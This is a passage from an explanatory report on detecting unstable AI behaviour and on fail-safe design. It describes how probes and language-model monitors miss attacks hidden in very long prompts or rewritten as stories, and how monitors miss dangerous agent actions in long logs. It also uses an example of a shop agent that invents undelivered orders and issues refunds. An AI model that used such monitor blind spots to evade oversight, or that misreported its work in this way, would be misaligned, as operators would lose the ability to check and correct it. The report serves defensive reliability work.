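The timing of the peak also mattered. In a separate run of 100 answers, accuracy was 46 percent when instability peaked in the first quarter of the answer, 35 percent when it peaked in the second quarter, and 14 percent when it peaked later. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early peak can be a useful correction that leaves the model enough room to stabilize, while a late one leaves too little. Only 14 answers had late peaks, so 14 percent means two correct answers. A live detector couldn't apply this distinction directly, because whether token 60 is early or late depends on how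 long the finished answer is.

The measure may reflect uncertainty more than instability. On the smaller model, D alone had an AUROC of about 52 percent, barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that consecutive tokens usually differ, even in good text. If a model predicts every word in "the van is late" with certainty, D is at its maximum at every step.

This measure also misses wrong answers that a model gives confidently. On ReClor, a logical reasoning test on which the models got very few questions right, higher instability tended to accompany correct answers.

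### Watching the course of actions

The tool-call entropy measure belongs to this group, and it tends to count busy, competent work as a meltdown. The robot study measures a different kind of disagreement by showing the model several slightly altered copies of the same camera image and comparing the actions it proposes. Large differences suggest that the robot's next move depends on irrelevant details.

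Operators can also have a language model read an agent's log, but *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a situation in which this can't work. The researchers built two classes of agent sessions that were statistically identical to a monitor with only one transcript. The monitor's accuracy at telling them apart stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent, whether a session had 2 turns or 64. A better monitor wouldn't have helped, because the transcript didn't contain the necessary information. The furniture shop's monitor would have the same difficulty if it read the agent's note about 212 undelivered orders but couldn't see the order book.

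### Why no detector comes with a guarantee

More data or a better algorithm can't remove every blind spot from a detector. A useful detector has to let some inputs through without an alarm, and if the unusual inputs all resemble those, it will miss every one. Designers can't rule this out by studying normal examples, because those don't show where the unusual inputs will appear.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study mathematically when an algorithm can learn from examples to detect unusual inputs. They identify a condition that must hold for such learning to be possible and prove that it is impossible in several settings. A guarantee therefore requires assumptions about the unusual inputs. They add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

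Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of success. The strict definition requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every case. If the amount can vary by case, several negative results become positive. This improves the theory, but an operator who doesn't know which case applies can't tell how much data is enough.

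If the input in this accident is extremely unusual, the results for handwritten digits suggest that it will be easier to detect as novel. Novelty helps much less with finding dangerous inputs, because some disturbances began with input that looked harmless, such as a repeated word or an ordinary delivery email.

### Ten unstable runs in a million

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose an operator handles a million runs a day, of which 10 become unstable. The detector catches 99 percent of unstable runs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. It therefore raises about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

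P(unstable | alarm) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

where s is the sensitivity (0.99), f is the false-alarm rate (0.01) and b is the share of runs that become unstable (0.00001). The result is about 0.1 percent. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the reviewers need 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, to find 10 unstable runs.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per day | Share that are real |
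|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,010 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 110 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 50% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would hardly change these figures. To make half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of instability. Such a low rate is hard even to verify. If a detector raises no alarms in 300,000 normal runs, its operator can be only about 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001 percent.

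Detectors in commercial use face the same problem. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their detectors, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Most of the detectors they tested still raised false alarms on 0.1 to 1 percent of ordinary short prompts. At a million such prompts a day, that would be 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms.

Combining two detectors gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A probe that needs little compute scored every prompt and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the invented example, a second detector as good as the first would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and still catch 9.8 of the 10 unstable runs, but only if the two make independent mistakes. If both react to long texts in a rare language, the second will also raise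 many of the first one's false alarms.

Alarms are more reliable when a disturbance affects many runs at once. Suppose a supplier's new invoice layout makes 30,000 of the million runs unstable. The detector then raises about 39,400 alarms, and three-quarters of them are real. A smaller outbreak would also be visible in the total number of alarms. If the false alarms are independent, their number varies by only about 100 from day to day, so even 500 extra alarms would be hard to explain by chance. Real traffic varies more than this, but a sudden rise in the total could still be informative to an operator, even when each alarm is almost worthless on its own. The total would not reveal a single unstable agent.

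### How long an alarm takes

A detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but responds later. Suppose an operator tolerates a failure rate of 5 percent and wants to know if it has risen to 20 percent. A monitor can keep a running score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 after each failed task and by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 after each success. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the failure rate is still 5 percent or lower, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

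If the failure rate has in fact risen to p, the typical delay in tasks is roughly

delay ≈ ln(1/β) / [p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))]

where τ is the tolerated failure rate and β is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm. The denominator measures how much evidence the average task provides.

| New failure rate | Delay with a 5% chance of a false alarm | Delay with a 0.1% chance |
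|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 tasks | 49 tasks |
| 8% | 371 tasks | 855 tasks |

Making false alarms fifty times less likely slightly more than doubles the detection delay. A smaller shift in the failure rate lengthens the delay much more, because a rate of 8 percent is hard to distinguish from one of 5 percent until the system has attempted many tasks.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a monitor based on the same idea. Each of 2,000 simulated streams had 2,000 tasks, and halfway through, the failure rate rose from 2 percent to either 8 or 20 percent. After an alarm, a fallback with a failure rate of 1 percent took over the remaining tasks. The monitor caught the large shift in every stream after 55 tasks on average. It caught the small one in only 45 percent of streams, with an average delay of 490 tasks. It didn't know the size of the shift in advance, which is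 one reason it took longer than the simple calculation suggests.

Acting on an alarm can cost more than it saves. With the large shift, the monitor cut average failures per stream from 219.9 to 40.6. Suppose a failure costs $100 and the fallback, perhaps a person doing the work by hand, costs an extra $15 per task. The total loss per stream then falls from $21,990 to $18,220. If the fallback costs $20, the loss rises to $22,940. The fallback prevents 19 failures per 100 tasks, so it saves money only if it costs less than $19 per task. For the small shift, the limit is $7.

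deVadoss warns that a regulator who counts only failures would see an improvement in all of these cases. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a failure could cost $100,000 instead of $100, a $20 fallback is cheap, and it makes sense to accept a great many false alarms.

All the data are synthetic, and the simulated monitor receives the outcome of each task immediately. A real shop might not discover a mistaken refund until it closes its monthly accounts. At a failure rate of 20 percent, 55 tasks include about 11 failures. Counting failures can therefore limit the damage from many small mistakes, but it comes too late if the first failure is irreversible. In that case the operator has to rely on detectors that check inputs, activations or probabilities before the agent acts.

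### Do monitors fail along with the model?

Detectors are often trained systems too, so an input unfamiliar to the model may also be unfamiliar to its detector. For example, Kramár and colleagues took probes trained on short prompts and tested them on attack requests hidden in very long stretches of computer code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
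|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe that uses only the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Sliding-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe computes a softmax-weighted average over all tokens. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens that each score 5 points higher than the harmless ones. The attack gets 75 percent of the weight among 1,000 harmless tokens, but only 0.3 percent among 900,000. In the longer input, the probe's final score depends almost entirely on the harmless tokens.

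Taking only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but a long text has more chances to contain one suspicious-looking token, which explains the 44 percent false alarm rate. The sliding-window probe compromises by averaging scores over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average. Once the researchers knew about the failure, they could also fix it by training the ordinary attention probe on long texts. That probe then missed 1.3 percent of long attacks, but training it cost about 22 times as much as training on short texts. Most of these probes did much worse against attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the sliding-window probe missed 42 percent of those. The probe that uses only the highest scores missed 4 percent, but its false alarms on long prompts would make it hard to use.

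Probes that predict whether an answer is correct also tend to get worse on unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from their training data. They scored each probe by how well it picked out the worst answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the better designs scored 0.63 on familiar data and between 0.26 and 0.46 on the four kinds of unfamiliar data.

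A much simpler method, which used the probability the model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57 throughout because it required no training. With one exception, it beat every probe on unfamiliar short answers. On long answers, it did no better than chance, and the probes also had little success outside their training data.

Probes trained on the new data could still distinguish good answers from bad ones, so the activations still contained information about correctness but apparently encoded it differently. This is a problem for detecting instability caused by a novel input, because a probe would have to be trained on that kind of input before the input arrived.

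Some probes remain more reliable when inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested one that detects when a model mixes up which facts in its context belong together. The researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference without retraining the probe. It remained more useful than the model's own confidence in all six models they tested, and in five of the six when they made two changes at once. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use a set of reference examples as anchors. When the researchers moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, these probes had an AUROC of 75.3 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for ordinary probes. All of these changes are much milder than an input like forty pages of garbled spreadsheet.

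Language models used as monitors can miss dangerous actions more often when logs are long. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger gave current models logs of coding agents and asked whether the agent had done anything dangerous. Logs from real work often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the dangerous action, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed it between 2 and 30 times as often as in the original logs. Reminding the monitor of its task throughout the log helped somewhat, as did checking the log at several points instead of only at the end.

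Long logs can also make monitors too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, a study of agents that make bank transfers, once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious on average than malicious ones. Changing the threshold for flagging a run does not make the scores useful when they are reversed like this.

The effect of session length varies between models. In another test from *The Oversight Gap*, the monitors had a second transcript for comparison and a rule to apply, so the task was possible. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. An operator therefore has to test each monitor on sessions as long as those it will monitor in use.

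An unusual input could also affect the agent and its monitor in the same way. If both run on the same model, a log that contains thousands of copies of one symbol may create false attention sinks in the monitor, as it did in the agent. Using a different model for the monitor would reduce this risk, but that model could still share the weakness, since LLaMA, Llama 3 and Mistral models all showed the repeated-word fault.

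## What does reliability engineering know about degrading gracefully?

An agent and its monitor can fail at the same time if they share a weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and builders of aircraft, railways and data centres have worked on it for decades. They assume that some faults will get past every test and alarm, so they also plan how a machine should behave when one does.

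### Five designs for one pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose its computer adjusts the dose to the patient's blood pressure. If the computer develops a fault, the pump's design determines what happens next.

| Design | What the faulty pump does | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-silent | Sends the motor correct commands or none at all | The computer notices its own fault |
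| Fail-stop | Halts before the fault has any visible effect, and lets other devices detect that it has halted | The computer notices its own fault in time |
| Fail-safe | Stops and clamps the tube | The patient can do without the drug for a while |
| Fail-operational | Carries on as before, using a second computer | The second computer doesn't have the same fault |
| Graceful degradation | Stops adjusting the dose but keeps pumping at the last rate a nurse confirmed | The simpler function still works |

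Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that other processors can detect the halt and still read a protected part of the halted processor's storage. This makes a fail-stop drug pump more useful than a fail-silent one. If a fail-silent pump stops sending data, nurses at their station can't tell whether its computer has halted or a cable has broken. With a fail-stop pump, they know that the computer has halted and can look up how much of the drug the patient has received.

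No computer can detect every fault in itself, so real processors only approximate fail-stop behaviour. Schlichting and Schneider aim for processors that behave this way with high probability.

Stopping an infusion pump's computer does not always protect the patient. A patient on a painkiller may come to little harm if the pump stops for an hour, but one on a drug that keeps up blood pressure could die within minutes. Stopping is a safe state for the first patient, but the second needs a pump that is fail-operational or degrades gracefully.

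### Planning a weaker service

Engineers usually design a fault-tolerant system for a limited number of failures, such as one broken computer at a time. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, note that real failures sometimes exceed the limit. The system may then behave in ways its specification doesn't allow, or become completely unavailable. They recommend adding graceful degradation to fault tolerance for such cases.

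In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) propose a way to state in advance what the system should do instead. The designer writes a family of specifications, each linked to a set of constraints. The more constraints hold, the more the system has to deliver. If S(C) is the set of behaviours that the specification allows under the constraints C, then

if C ⊆ D, then S(D) ⊆ S(C)

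For the pump, one constraint could be that the blood-pressure sensor works, and another that the link to the pharmacy works. When both hold, the pump must match the dose to the blood pressure, follow the latest prescription and stay below a maximum rate. If the sensor fails, the pump no longer has to match the dose to the blood pressure. If the link fails, it no longer has to follow the latest prescription. If both fail, its only remaining requirement is to stay below the maximum rate.

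This weakest specification is the most important one for an unprecedented input, which may break an assumption nobody thought to list. The pump can reliably meet it only if something other than the faulty computer enforces the maximum rate, such as a mechanical limit on the motor's speed.

*Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2017) points out that a system sometimes can't return to a state from which it can meet its full specification again. For example, a drug pump that has delivered a double dose can't take it back. Resuming the normal rate may then be wrong, so the designer has to specify separately what the pump should do.

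*Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* uses "graceful degradation" in a stricter sense. When too many components fail, the whole system may fail too, but only in the same way as its components. If a drug pump's two controllers can fail only by halting, the pump should also fail only by halting, never by doubling the dose.

### A pump with three levels of service

A fallback makes a pump more complicated, so a hospital needs a way to decide whether the fallback is worth having. In 1980 John Meyer, an engineer at the University of Michigan, proposed assessing performance and reliability together, which he called "performability". In *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability*, he starts with a performance variable, such as the level of service, and calculates the probability of each value. The probability-weighted average summarises the result.

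Suppose a simple pump works 99 percent of the time and is stopped the other 1 percent. A more complex pump's main mode fails 2 percent of the time, but in 95 percent of those cases the pump switches to a fixed rate. It therefore runs at the fixed rate 1.9 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.95) and is stopped 0.1 percent of the time.

| Level of service | Value | Simple pump | Pump with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
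| Adjusts the dose | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| Fixed rate | 0.6 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Stopped | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Weighted average | | 0.990 | 0.991 |

The averages are almost equal, but the pump with the fallback is stopped only a tenth as often. If stopping does serious harm, the hospital should give it a negative value. With a value of −20, the averages become 0.79 for the simple pump and 0.97 for the one with the fallback.

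Even then, an average doesn't show how the interruptions are distributed. One percent of a week is about 100 minutes, which could be one long gap or a hundred gaps of one minute. A patient might survive the short gaps but not the long one. Meyer's method can account for this if Y measures, for example, the longest gap in a week.

The result also depends heavily on how often the fallback works when it is needed. If it takes over in 40 percent of failures instead of 95 percent, the complex pump is stopped 1.2 percent of the time, which is more than the simple one. The two pumps are stopped for the same share of the time when the fallback works in half of failures.

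### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A fail-operational machine needs a backup without the same fault. Two computers rarely wear out at the same time, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

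Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more cases and checked the answers against a program that had already undergone several million tests.

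Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But they failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The predictions in this table are based on the programs' individual failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same test | Tests predicted by independence | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
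| Two | About 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so they can't all have come from one teacher or one course.

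Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose programs never fail on 98 percent of inputs, and have an even chance of failing on the other 2 percent. Each program then fails on 1 percent of all inputs. Independence would predict that two programs fail together on 0.01 percent. In fact both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5 percent of the total and fifty times the prediction. In general, if θ is the chance that a program fails on a particular input,

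P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

An input that is hard for the main system because it is so unusual is likely to be hard for the backup as well, so it is risky to rely on a backup to handle very novel inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. The most prominent was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, later the lead author of the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote him as blaming their "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his former students also thought the task was too small and the testing inadequate. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a stricter process with rules to isolate the teams and explicit requirements for their programs to differ.

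Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They argued that a later UCLA experiment couldn't contradict theirs because it counted identical faults and didn't test whether failures coincided. That experiment's specification was so detailed that the teams had little room to write different programs. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

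This is one side's account of the dispute, but its answer on independence is convincing. Comparing numbers of identical faults can't settle the separate question of whether a stricter process would greatly reduce joint failures.

Backups still helped in the experiment. Single programs failed on average on about one test in 1,400, while groups of three that voted failed on about one in 25,000. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on roughly one in 900,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini likewise conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that diverse programs bring some gain in reliability, but that researchers disagree about its size.

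Designers also can't measure the gain from redundancy when the required reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming, at that level, that redundant versions of a program fail independently. Aviation authorities commonly expect at most one critical failure in a billion hours, and a single test machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

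Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with them. But if one model writes all the versions, it may misread the same sentence of the specification every time.

Comparing the outputs of two programs to catch errors is easier when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the system that controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. Neither system had to work out which program was right, but both would miss an error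 that the two programs shared.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when identical backups process a number outside the expected range. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket measured its position and movement with two units that had the same hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

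Both units also ran a program that aligned their instruments before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because engineers had designed it for the older Ariane 4, where this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. It had no use in flight on either rocket.

The program converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. This was safe on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value became too large about 37 seconds into the launch sequence. The conversion failed in the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, in the active one.

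The specification required a unit to report any such error, save a record and shut down its processor. A shut-down unit couldn't restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation was too hard. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The rocket turned sharply and began to break up at 39 seconds.

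This was not graceful by the standard of *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory*, because the units failed by shutting down while the rocket failed by steering hard in the wrong direction. A fail-stop unit would have clearly signalled to the computer that it had halted, but without another source of measurements the rocket would still have been lost. One fail-safe worked as planned, automatically destroying the rocket after it started to break up.

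The Board wrote that the decision to shut down "finally proved fatal" and traced it to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with a defective chip and switching to a healthy unit makes sense, but if both units have the same design error, the same rule shuts down both. The Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data, and that engineers should treat software as faulty until they have shown it is correct.

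Its advice on sensors suited this rocket, since the overflowing value served no purpose and the other measurements were still good. The same advice would be riskier for the infusion pump, because a pump that keeps adjusting the dose based on its best guess from a broken sensor could do more harm than one that holds a fixed rate. Whether a faulty unit should continue depends on what still works without it and how wrong its output could be.

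Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that they had used flight-path data to check this. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units, so they couldn't reveal the fault.

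The Ariane failure closely parallels the first half of the feared AI accident, in which a novel input makes the system unstable. A novel condition caused an overflow that destroyed the useful data, and the machine behaved erratically within a fraction of a second. No person could have understood and corrected the fault in the remaining two seconds. However, the software was a conventional program with an exact limit, and a simulation with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault. A large neural network has no short list of variables to check like the seven in Ariane's software.

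### Failures that outlast their trigger

A metastable failure continues after its trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) explains that this happens in networks of computers when a temporary shock starts a process that keeps the system overloaded.

Charapko (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Retries could keep such a system overloaded even after a brief surge in traffic ends. Suppose the surge makes requests time out, and every client sends its request a second time. After the surge, the 750 normal requests a second become 1,500, which is still more than the system can handle, so more requests time out and the clients keep retrying.

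To recover, the operator therefore has to cut new requests below the normal level, to under 500 a second, so that even twice as many fit within the capacity. Once the backlog has cleared and the retries have stopped, the system can handle 750 a second again. The same traffic can leave the system working or broken, depending on what happened before.

In a blog post, Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, quotes Bronson's team as saying that the root cause is the feedback loop rather than the trigger. Many triggers can start the same loop, so removing one doesn't prevent the next failure. In the example, engineers could limit how often clients retry.

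Retries could also keep human reviewers overloaded after the original problem is over. A team of 20 reviewers that can clear a total of 20 requests a minute will eventually work through a backlog if only 15 new requests arrive each minute. But if every AI agent resends its request after a long wait, 30 requests arrive each minute and the queue keeps growing.

When an agent treats its own mistaken notes as evidence, the problem resembles a metastable failure, since correcting the original email may no longer help. The comparison is only partial, because the agent has a false belief rather than an overload. But in both cases the repair has to break the loop, for example by deleting the agent's notes or blocking the overloaded system's retries.

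Metastable failures are uncommon. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by Amazon employees, considers the usual protections effective against the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. But some of those protections, such as retries, can also sustain a metastable failure. Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. This matters here because an unprecedented input could start a loop that nobody has seen.

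### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon almost never has a simpler system take over when the main one fails. Jacob Gabrielson explains why in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He distinguishes fallback, which does the job by a different method, from failover, which repeats it on another copy of the same system.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which it looked up in a database. The database couldn't handle all the requests, so engineers stored recent answers in a cache on each web server. If a cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

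This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

The engineers had built the caches because the database couldn't handle the traffic, and then relied on the database to handle it when the caches failed. Gabrielson also argues that fallback code is hard to test and runs so rarely that mistakes can stay hidden for years. By the time it runs, its programmers may have forgotten how it works, and conditions are already bad.

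The pump example shows why rare use is a problem. The pump with a fallback was better only if the fallback worked often enough. To be 95 percent confident that it works at least 95 percent of the time, the hospital would need 59 successful switches in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At one drill a month, that would take almost five years. Even then, the drills might not reproduce the conditions of a real failure.

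Gabrielson prefers to make the main system more reliable or to supply it with what it needs in advance. AWS, for example, sends its servers access credentials that remain valid for many hours, so a short interruption in delivery has no immediate effect. If a second method is necessary, he recommends using it all the time alongside the main one. The furniture shop could have a simple program handle some refunds every day, and would then notice if a change to the order system broke that program.

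The argument against fallback is weaker where lives are at stake or where nobody knows how to make the main system reliable enough. Gabrielson accepts that an airport needs whiteboards in case its display screens fail. An operator of a large AI model may be in a similar position, because more spending on engineering can't alone make the model safe for every possible input. In that case, Amazon's experience is a reason to use the fallback regularly and check that it can carry the full load.

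### What carries over to neural networks?

Reliability engineering's methods for degrading gracefully work best when parts fail independently, the specification is clear and errors are detectable. All three conditions are doubtful for a large neural network.

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they may respond to a strange input in the same way, as Ariane's identical units did. Averaging several runs helps only with errors that vary between attempts, which behave somewhat like random hardware failures. An error that recurs across runs is more like a design fault, and even a different model may share it, as happened with the repeated-word fault.

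The inside of a network also lacks the boundaries that engineers use to contain a failure. Gray (1985) compares two ways of building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had human neurons in mind, calculated that his design would need 20,000 times as many parts. Gray explains that it needed so many because a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine. Modern computers consist of modules that either work properly or stop, so one spare for each module can be enough.

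A neural network's layers and attention heads aren't modules in Gray's sense. They don't stop when they go wrong, and damage to a handful of neurons can ruin the whole model's output.

Specifying what the network should do is just as hard. Herlihy and Wing's method requires a precise description of full service and of each weaker service. "Answer the customer helpfully" is too vague. A designer can write some exact rules, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, but can't write them for everything a chatbot might say.

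An exact specification also makes errors easier to detect. A program can catch a NaN before it reaches the user, so fail-stop behaviour is possible for that kind of error. It can't detect a fluent false statement in the same way. Comparing two models helps detect errors when they choose between "approve" and "refuse", but two correct essays will differ in almost every sentence. Even in Knight and Leveson's field, rounding made correct programs appear to disagree in an earlier experiment.

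The best reply to these doubts is that engineers can treat the network as a part that may produce any output, and design the rest of the system to tolerate that. The network itself then doesn't have to fail gracefully. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* describes a precedent from the 1970s, a computer whose designers made no assumptions about how a unit would fail, because complex chips can go wrong in very subtle ways. They distinguished only between failed and working units, and looked mainly for corrupted data.

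The furniture shop could apply this idea without understanding why its agent invents undelivered orders. A separate program could check each refund against the order book, limit the daily total and hold payments until the evening. These rules have a clear specification, and staff can test them every day. The Simplex architecture takes a similar approach, pairing a complex controller with a simpler and more trustworthy one.

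But such rules protect only against harm that a simple program can recognise. A refund limit works because money is easy to count and the bank can wait until evening. If the same agent tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas, the refund limit won't stop the message. The shop would need another way to judge what the agent writes, probably another model.

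## What would a fail-safe design for a large AI system look like?

Anyone designing a fail-safe AI system first has to choose its safe state. For a chatbot, an error message is usually enough. The choice is harder for machines that move and for agents partway through a task, and a bad choice can injure people.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

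Pulling over usually reduces risk, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise explained in a November 2023 recall notice, which covered 950 cars, that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car had started to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The dragging lasted only seconds, so remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent it.

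The robotaxi chose its safe state using the same mistaken picture of its surroundings that had made a safe state necessary. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the San Francisco blackout, when they stood still and blocked the streets. Designers can guard against both problems by working out what each candidate safe state would do if the system had misread the situation. For example, pulling over by mistake after a collision can kill someone, which is worse than blocking a lane by mistakenly staying put.

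*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, concludes that no single response is safe for every robot. Stopping suits a stationary arm, but a balancing robot may fall over if it stops, and one carrying a person or holding a hot object may hurt someone. The survey recommends a response that fits the task, such as a controlled retreat or setting the load down. Some software tasks also have no harmless way to stop.

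| Task | What an immediate stop could do | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Leave an unfinished draft | None needed |
| Carrying a hot pan | Leave a robot holding it near people | Put the pan down on a clear surface, then stop |
| Moving customer records to a new database | Leave half the records in each | Undo the current batch, then stop |
| Trading shares | Leave investments that nobody is managing | Make no new trades and hand the rest to a person |
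| Chatting with someone in a crisis | Leave the person without a reply | Show a prepared message and connect a trained person |

All but the report require further action when the model is least reliable, so something other than the model should be able to carry out that action.

### How the Simplex architecture works

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described one way to arrange this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple controller that engineers can trust. A small program switches between them in a cycle:

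1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts where that command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Engineers work out in advance which states the simple controller can recover from. These states form the recovery region, and the switch has to act before the machine leaves it.

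Suppose a warehouse cart is approaching a wall, and its simple controller does nothing but brake. The switch may let the complex controller continue for one more cycle only if

d > v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)² / (2b)

where d is the distance to the wall, v the cart's speed, T the time between checks, a the strongest acceleration the complex controller can command and b the braking deceleration. The first two terms give the distance the cart covers if the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The last is the braking distance from the resulting speed.

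At 2 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and both a and b equal to 2 metres per second squared, the switch must act at 1.42 metres. Braking from the current speed takes only 1 metre, but a switch that waited until 1 metre would act too late if the last command was to accelerate. With a check every half second, the distance grows to 3.5 metres. A slow switch, such as a second language model that takes seconds to answer, is therefore a poor choice for a fast machine.

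The switch works the same way whether the complex controller's bad command came from a strange input, an overflow or a wrong goal. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a similar division for robots. A model may propose a grasp or a path, but separate local controllers limit speed and force. Collision protection reacts without waiting for high-level reasoning, and the model can't override it. The whole response, from detecting a hazard to moving the motors, must finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable.

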